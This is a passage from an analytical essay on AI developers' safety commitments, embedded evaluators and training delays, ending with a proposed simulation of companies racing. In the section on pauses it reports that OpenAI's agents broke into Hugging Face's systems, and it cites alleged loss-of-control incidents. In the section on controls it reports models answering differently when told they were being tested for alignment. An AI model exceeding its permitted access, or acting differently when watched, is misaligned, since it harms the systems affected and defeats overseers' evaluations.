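| Publishing | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrowly defined redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
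| Explaining the limits | METR can publicly dispute redactions | Apollo can explain how restrictions affect its conclusions |

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits essential to the project. The other assessors have narrower tasks. METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

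OpenAI therefore only partly kept its pledge. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, as a safety researcher complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

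A dispute in October also raised doubts about how freely OpenAI's staff can talk to outsiders. OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed over how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report that Formosa Deportiva republished as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes their account.

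Anthropic's arrangements have weaknesses too. METR is the only evaluator with the highest level of access, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

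Two weeks after OpenAI announced its narrower terms, Anthropic added new commitments instead of withdrawing old ones. A tit-for-tat player that regarded the narrower terms as defection would have reduced its own commitments. Anthropic's response would fit a forgiving player, one that would have let evaluators in whatever OpenAI did, or one that thought OpenAI had done enough.

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, competition for staff can make rivals match each other's precautions even when nobody would punish them for refusing. However, his evidence is his own experience of recruiting, and he has an interest in believing that Anthropic's example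 works.

### The accord and the US–China dialogue

On 29 September Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that they agreed to independent evaluations. The companies signed together at the government's invitation, so the signatures don't show whether any signed because the others did.

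The accord is voluntary, and President Donald Trump praised the executives for "self-policing". In the commitment model by Han and colleagues, penalties had to be large enough to make cheating unprofitable. Under the accord, a company that breaks its word risks criticism, and its rivals can check its conduct only to the extent that its evaluators are free to publish their findings.

The accord may have made it easier for OpenAI to deliver less than Altman had promised. OpenAI's November announcement cited the accord but, Mowshowitz observes, not Altman's earlier pledge. He thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the accord. A vague promise that everyone makes can give a company an easier standard to meet than a specific promise to match one rival.

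Governments have moved less than the companies. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Later in September, the White House announced steps towards an incident hotline and further cooperation with China, which Amodei applauded. A hotline could help each country learn of the other's accidents, but it would not require either to slow down.

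### Pauses that followed accidents

OpenAI made larger sacrifices in August and September, but they are weak evidence of reciprocity. It had just lost control of its own agents, which gave it reason to pause training regardless of what its rivals did. In July, a large group of its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It paused training again in September after further incidents involving its agents. OpenAI says in *People must remain in control of the future* that the September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

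The accident did influence a rival, though. Amodei says he wants to slow down because of the accident and because AI now helps to build its successors. He argues that every leading company should act as if the accident had happened to it. The accident's effect on him resembles what happens when players learn that a shared threat is more serious than they thought. Each may then become more cautious without expecting anything in return.

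### The delay in November

Anthropic's next move is a better test because it delayed the company's own work and, according to the company, no incident prompted it. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work.

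Amodei called six weeks very substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart. The delay would give up about half of Anthropic's lead over a rival three months behind. However, smaller research projects continued, and the company had announced two models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. It had also postponed the general release of some other advanced models.

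Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this wait far too short to avert the danger. Amodei calls it a small first step and wants a law requiring everyone to wait an initial 60 to 90 days.

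Rivals such as OpenAI and Google can see when Anthropic releases a model, but not when it starts training one. They have to rely on Anthropic's own account of the delay unless its evaluators report on it.

OpenAI published its own statement a few hours later. It proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, which companies could raise as their safety methods improved, but did not offer a matching delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) presents the statement as a response to Amodei, though a few hours is little time to write one. OpenAI also promised to publish its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, as a guide to how capable they are. Rivals could check this figure, but OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that companies calculate perplexity differently, which makes comparison difficult.

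Google kept releasing models during the autumn. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's proposals, counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Even if the count is right, the last came out before Anthropic announced its delay, so Google wasn't taking advantage of a pause it knew about.

### Other explanations

Critics suspect that Anthropic wants to protect its lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company calling for a slowdown was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. If all companies slow down equally, the leader stays ahead. That motive could explain Amodei's call for coordination in September, but not a delay that Anthropic imposed only on itself.

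The share offering has a similar problem as an explanation. Talk of dangerous, rapidly improving AI may have attracted investors in September, but Anthropic had already raised $81.3 billion by 19 November, so announcing a training delay 11 days later could not have helped to sell those shares. The announcement could still have improved the company's reputation with customers, staff and legislators.

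Regulation gives both companies another reason to act, because rules that only large companies can afford to follow could keep out competitors. Critics accuse Anthropic of seeking such rules. Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a leaked draft bill the company had promoted was not clearly better than no law, because it would have overridden so much state law. An Anthropic lobbyist then promised to revise it. Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by the end of November Amodei was arguing that federal law should be a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Anthropic seems to have been responding to its critics rather than to a rival.

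OpenAI was under more direct legal pressure. California sued it in the week of its November announcement, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI had said in October that it was finalising the contracts for the assessment programme, so the lawsuit can't have caused the programme. But the company could have expected legal trouble after the summer's incidents, and the Federal Trade Commission had already begun investigating the whole industry.

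The evidence for reciprocity is stronger for Altman's promise of employee-like access on 12 September than for the programme that followed. Amodei's offer explains the promise, but by November OpenAI had enough other reasons to admit assessors that it might have done so without the offer.

### Reasons for not slowing down

Fear of a rival country is the most openly stated reason for not pausing. Amodei rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and also because of AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely. He says that American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, which limits how long American companies could pause while China continued.

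He therefore combines cooperation with measures to hold China back. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and stronger protection against model theft. These measures could give American companies more time to be careful, but they could also make an offer of cooperation look like an attempt to win, which is how *Global Times* interpreted it. This is close to the security dilemma, although the restrictions are meant to preserve a lead as well as provide safety.

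Evidence about scarce money and computing power is less direct. Jasmine Sun writes in a *New York Times* article, summarised in The Week's *Anthropic*, that Anthropic will use the money from its share offering to buy more computing power and reach self-improving AI "before its rivals do". This is a journalist's account of the company's aims, and Anthropic did not give it as a reason for refusing to slow down. It suggests that even $81 billion may not relieve the pressure, because how much a company needs depends on how much its rivals can spend.

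OpenAI says it has to make safety decisions without knowing what standards rival companies follow. It wants the industry to agree on common standards so that careful companies don't lose out to careless ones. Unlike Amodei, OpenAI does not explain what role governments should play or what should happen to a company that breaks the rules.

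## A simulation that would test the question

Real developers have faced one another only a few times, and each time they had several reasons to act as they did. A simulation can repeat the same situation hundreds of times while changing only one thing. The design below is a proposal that nobody has run.

### Five companies

The five companies, Alder, Birch, Cedar, Damson and Elm, each have one unit of computing power, which costs 3 points a round to run. Each starts with 300 points of money, enough to survive a hundred rounds without earning anything. A company's capability grows by 1 step in a Safe round and 1.5 steps in an Unsafe one.

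Each round, a company makes a single move against all four rivals and earns the average of its standard payoffs against them. If k rivals play Safe, it earns 0.75k by playing Safe and 1 + k by playing Unsafe. Five Safe companies therefore earn 3 points each, five Unsafe companies earn 1 each, and a lone Unsafe company earns 5. The grim-trigger threshold is still 0.5.

The simulation has no prize for finishing first, because a large prize would make retaliation almost useless, as in the short races that Han and colleagues modelled. A researcher could add a prize once the simpler version works.

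### The order of events

1. The program announces δ, the running cost and any threat in force.
2. All the companies choose Safe or Unsafe at the same moment.
3. The program pays each company according to the true moves and adds to its capability.
4. Each company pays its running cost. One that can't pay in full closes for good.
5. Any threat strikes.
6. The program publishes a report of every company's move. Each report has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong.
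7. A random draw decides whether the next round counts.

If a company saw its actual income, it could work out its rivals' true moves. During play, the program therefore shows it only a balance estimated from the published reports.

If play stopped with probability 1 − δ after each round, three in four games at δ = 0.25 would end after one round, too soon to observe a breakdown. The program therefore always plays at least 30 rounds and reveals only afterwards how many of them counted. Points from later rounds don't count, so the incentives are the same as if play had stopped at random. At δ = 0.95, some games run longer than 30 rounds, up to a limit of 100.

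### Six rounds by hand

A version with two companies, Alder and Birch, shows how the rules work. Each starts with 6 points and plays tit-for-tat, but Alder also chooses Unsafe whenever it has fewer than 5 points. All reports are correct. In round three only, a chip shortage raises the running cost from 3 points to 5.

| Round | Running cost | Alder | Birch | Alder's money afterwards | Birch's money afterwards | Capability (Alder, Birch) |
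|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Safe | Safe | 6 | 6 | 1, 1 |
| 2 | 3 | Safe | Safe | 6 | 6 | 2, 2 |
| 3 | 5 | Safe | Safe | 4 | 4 | 3, 3 |
| 4 | 3 | Unsafe | Safe | 6 | 1 | 4.5, 4 |
| 5 | 3 | Safe | Unsafe | 3 | 3 | 5.5, 5.5 |
| 6 | 3 | Unsafe | Safe | 5 | 0 | 7, 6.5 |

The shortage is over by round four, but cooperation doesn't return. Alder's fear of running out affects its move only in that round, and ordinary tit-for-tat produces every later move. The companies take turns defecting, which earns each an average of 2.5 points a round, half a point less than it needs, and Birch closes in round eight.

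If each company had started with one more point, Alder would have had 5 points after the shortage and would have stayed Safe. If Birch had forgiven the defection in round four, both companies would have carried on, but Birch would have had only one point left.

### What to measure

Mutual cooperation is the share of pairs of companies in which both are Safe. It is 100 per cent when all five are Safe and 60 per cent when four are. Cooperation is established once at least four companies have been Safe for three rounds in a row. It breaks down in the first of five consecutive rounds with fewer than four Safe companies, and recovers once at least four have again been Safe for three rounds in a row. If there are only two companies, the threshold is two instead of four. In the example, cooperation is established by round three and breaks down in round four.

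The analysis should count games in which cooperation never begins separately from the rest. It should also include games that end before cooperation breaks down, recording that cooperation lasted at least until the end. Leaving these games out would make cooperation look more fragile than it is.

### What to vary

The starting point is δ = 0.95, ample savings and no threat. The researcher first changes one factor at a time and then runs all 36 combinations:

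- **Continuation probability:** 0.95, 0.75 or 0.25, fixed for the whole game.
- **Resources:** ample; everything halved, including payoffs, savings and running costs; or subsistence, where savings are zero and mutual Safe play earns exactly the running cost.
- **Threat:** none; private, where each company has a 21 per cent chance of failing each round; shared, where each Unsafe company adds 10 percentage points to the chance that a disaster ends the game for everyone; or rival, where any company at least half a step behind the leader has a 30 per cent chance of a takeover each round.

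Scarcity and threats begin without warning in round 11 and end after round 20, which leaves ten rounds to look for recovery. The players don't know when the scarcity and threats will end. After a private failure or a takeover, a new owner runs the company and starts level with the leader, while the old owner earns nothing more. The group therefore shrinks only when a company runs out of money. A sole survivor earns 3 points a round.

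### What the theory predicts

Having four rivals makes cooperation much riskier than having one, because a single Unsafe company sets off every grim-trigger player. Suppose each rival independently plays either grim trigger or always Unsafe, and is a grim-trigger player with probability q. At δ = 0.95, if all four play grim trigger, Alder gains 36 points by doing the same instead of always being Unsafe. If even one does not, Alder loses between 1 and 1.75 points in the first round and gains nothing later. Grim trigger is therefore worthwhile if

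38q⁴ ≥ 1 + q,

which requires q to be at least 44 per cent. Against a single rival, 2.7 per cent would be enough. The table gives the same figure for each threat, assuming that the threat lasts and savings are ample.

| Threat | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.75 | δ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 73% | No likelihood is enough |
| Private | 73% | 90% | No likelihood is enough |
| Shared | 38% | 67% | No likelihood is enough |
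| Rival | 76% | 83% | No likelihood is enough |

These figures leave out wrong reports, which would raise all the percentages but not change their order within a column. The figures lead to the following predictions, all compared with the starting point.

| Change | Predicted effect on mutual cooperation | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| δ falls to 0.75 or 0.25 | Falls, most at 0.25 | No fall, or as much cooperation at 0.25 as at 0.75 |
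| Everything halved | None | A change of more than 5 percentage points |
| Subsistence | Falls at every δ where there was cooperation to lose | No fall |
| Private threat | Falls to the level of a game with δ = 0.75 and no threat | A level clearly above or below that |
| Shared threat | Rises slightly | A fall, or a rise just as large at δ = 0.25 |
| Rival threat | Falls, and by more at δ = 0.95 than at 0.75 | No fall, or a larger fall at 0.75 |

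The private threat allows the fair test proposed in the opening discussion of hazards. A company that survives each round with probability 0.79 in a game with δ = 0.95 has about a 0.75 chance (0.79 × 0.95) of reaching the next round. If people or models cooperate less under the threat than at δ = 0.75 without one, they are reacting to the danger itself as well as to the shorter future.

The rival threat should damage cooperation more when the future is long, even though a long future usually helps cooperation. A company that falls behind risks losing all its later income, which is worth more at δ = 0.95.

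At subsistence, a single Unsafe move drives out the other four companies at once, because each Safe company then earns 2.25 points and needs 3. At δ = 0.95, the Unsafe company can expect 62 points, compared with 60 from cooperating. In a second version, a sole survivor earns nothing. This cuts the Unsafe company's expected total to 5, so cooperation should stay close to its usual level. The companies are equally poor in both versions, so if cooperation fell by the same amount in both, the cause would be poverty itself rather than the reward for being the sole survivor, and the formulas would be wrong.

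When the factors are combined, a shared threat should protect very poor companies from one another only if they expect a long future. At δ = 0.95, the threat lowers the value of driving out the others from 62 points to 56, because the Unsafe move might end the game. Cooperating, worth 60 points, is then better. At δ = 0.75, driving the others out is still better, at 13.1 points to 12 for cooperating.

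### Who makes the decisions

The simulation should run scripted strategies first, because anyone can calculate how they should behave and use the result to check the program. The chance that at least one of five reports is wrong is 9.6 per cent a round. Five grim-trigger companies should therefore cooperate for about ten rounds on average, and 64 per cent of such groups should break down within ten rounds, even in the untreated games, which have no scarcity or threat and provide the baseline. Tit-for-tat needs a new definition with five companies, such as choosing Safe if reports showed that at least three rivals were Safe.

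Learning agents can show what behavior the incentives produce after long training. They would have to train on games with and without each threat, since an agent can't learn how to respond to a threat it has never faced. Independent learners may learn to defect with or without a threat, as in the earlier training experiments, so the comparison also needs learners that take account of one another.

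Language models can follow the written rules without training, and they are cheap enough to test in many conditions. Of the four, people are the most like company managers, but they are expensive. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 60 per cent in the share of groups that break down, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, requires about 390 games per condition. All 36 conditions would require at least 2.1 million decisions from each model. For people, detecting even a change of 20 percentage points takes about 100 groups, or 500 participants, per condition. A study with people could therefore test two or three of the most important conditions, such as the private threat and the matching game without a threat.

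If learning agents followed the predictions and language models did not, the incentives would work as calculated, but the language models would be responding to something else, which the controls should help identify.

### Controls

**Words and letters.** The instructions should label the moves with letters, swap the letters in half the games, and not mention AI companies in the main runs. Pham and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct play their race under several stories, with the moves labelled P and Q. The model's play varied with the story when P meant Safe, but not when Q did. They treat this as a warning, not a firm result, because the model also failed their test of understanding. Testing several versions of the rules would show how much a result depends on the wording.

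A model may behave better when it knows it is being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Adding one sentence that said they were being tested for alignment with human values lowered the average from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average fell. The chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the models without the sentence, but civilian deaths had the largest influence on 12 with it. Mentioning safety testing in a simulation might therefore increase cooperation and also change how models respond to danger, so half the games should include such a sentence.

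Before playing, each model should show that it understands the rules by calculating the next balance and capability from a list of moves. The program should still calculate these values during the game. Pham and colleagues found that showing Qwen a verified calculation raised its accuracy on questions about the race from 52 to 76 per cent. But help may also change how a model plays: Unsafe choices rose from 52 to 61 per cent when a card listed the immediate consequences of each move, though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

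A seed fixes the random draws, so two conditions with the same seed have the same wrong reports and the same ending. Hansen and colleagues used the same five seeds in every version of their energy simulation. Reusing seeds is sound, but five are too few. Each game should count as one observation, because its 150 or more decisions depend on one another.

**The simulation would include both mixed groups of models and groups of copies of one model.** *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, a study by Za, Panos and Čuhel of seven models and more than 200,000 decisions, found that different models reacted in opposite ways to an instruction to be rational. It also found that models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices matched their own as with a copy of themselves. Five copies of one model may therefore cooperate simply because their choices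 match, and mixed groups would remove much of this effect.

In some games, one player should face four scripted rivals whose moves the researcher randomizes. Fernández Domingos and Han point out that an opponent's last move depends on everything both players did before, so their finding that people copy that move doesn't show that the move caused the copying. Randomizing the moves would remove this dependence. It would also help distinguish a model that retaliates from one that would have played Unsafe anyway.

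The simulation could also test whether the number of companies matters. In Pham and colleagues' races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time. They can't say whether group size caused the differences, because it also changed the payoffs. The proposed game averages each company's payoffs over its rivals, which keeps T, R, P and S the same in groups of any size, so it could test the effect of group size alone.

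The researcher should register the predictions, measures and rules for excluding games before starting, so that the main findings don't depend on analyses chosen afterwards. The main findings of the race experiment with human participants did depend on such analyses.

### Whether models playing companies predict companies

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes a simulation of the AI industry in which language models play AI providers, their funders and a regulator. The providers, with invented names such as Orion Labs and Apex AI, divide their effort between research, safety and products. Their descriptions are based on the public positioning of real companies and contain no instructions about how to behave. But one company's description includes the belief that safety research requires building frontier models, and the phrase "race to the top". If the model playing that company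 spends heavily on safety, it may be imitating the company's public image, and the result would be weak evidence of what the real company does when money runs short.

Character descriptions of this kind can outweigh the incentives. When Pham and colleagues switched models from the most cautious of six assigned personalities to the boldest, Unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points.

War games offer a more direct test, because researchers can give the same exercise to models and to people with relevant training. In *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), 214 national security experts in 48 teams advised an American president during a crisis near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulated teams of six in the same crisis. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The two newer models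 were no closer to the experts than GPT-3.5, though all three are now old.

The simulated teams are especially relevant to companies, where people with different aims make decisions together. The team members hardly disagreed in their discussions. Describing all of them as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what the team did, which is hard to reconcile with the strong effect of personalities in the race. This may be because the race personalities described an attitude to the choice the model had to make, whereas a team member's character had to influence the outcome through a discussion. A panel of models playing an executive, an investor and a head of safety might therefore agree too easily to show how a company settles its internal disputes.

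A comparison using newer models found less agreement with people. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models four crisis exercises that American university students had played. In one exercise, companies including Amazon, Google and Microsoft had to respond to a wildfire. The models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so random choices would have matched the students' choices about as often as the models' did in the second round.

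Part of that decline may come from the method. The wildfire exercise, which had the highest agreement, lasted only one round, so it is missing from the second-round figures. The students also discussed the results of round one before choosing again, while the published prompt asked each model to decide both rounds for every side in a single answer, so the models may have lacked the information the students were responding to. The proposed simulation would avoid this by having each model choose for one company, one round at a time.

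In all four exercises, the models explained their choices in terms of stability and cooperation, and rarely in terms of power or rivalry. If models playing developers reason the same way, a simulation would understate how readily cooperation breaks down. But this bias varies between models. Payne reports that the models in his simulated nuclear crises played in much the same style as earlier models from the same companies had in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, where Google's had been ruthless.

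Models are easier to predict than companies. Za and colleagues needed only five to ten trial scenarios to forecast a model's behavior in new ones, and on average their forecasts accounted for about half of the variation. Researchers can't run such trials on a company. They could ask a model trained before September 2026 to predict how OpenAI would answer Anthropic's offer on outside evaluators, but a few correct guesses about a few companies would prove little. The simulation's cooperation rates are therefore not forecasts for the industry.

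### People playing AI companies

Role-play with people includes some of what the models leave out. In the exercise Intelligence Rising, players act for governments and for developers such as Microsoft and Baidu as they compete to build radically transformative AI. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who oversaw 43 games in four years. Players often reached international agreements, which then came under strain, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

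This evidence is about what people can imagine doing, and it comes from facilitators' judgements rather than a count of moves. There was no matching set of games without a crisis, so the exercise can't show how often a crisis ends cooperation that would otherwise have lasted. Players also risk nothing of their own, and a facilitator's choice of events can push a game towards conflict or agreement.

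Such games are most useful for finding moves that the simulation lacks. Its five companies can't sign an agreement, steal a rival's work or ask a government to intervene. The next version could let them sign a promise to be Safe, with a penalty for breaking it. It could then introduce the same shortage or threat with and without the promise. Facilitators could run both versions with people and record every move, to see whether an agreement that holds in normal times also holds when a company is about to fail.
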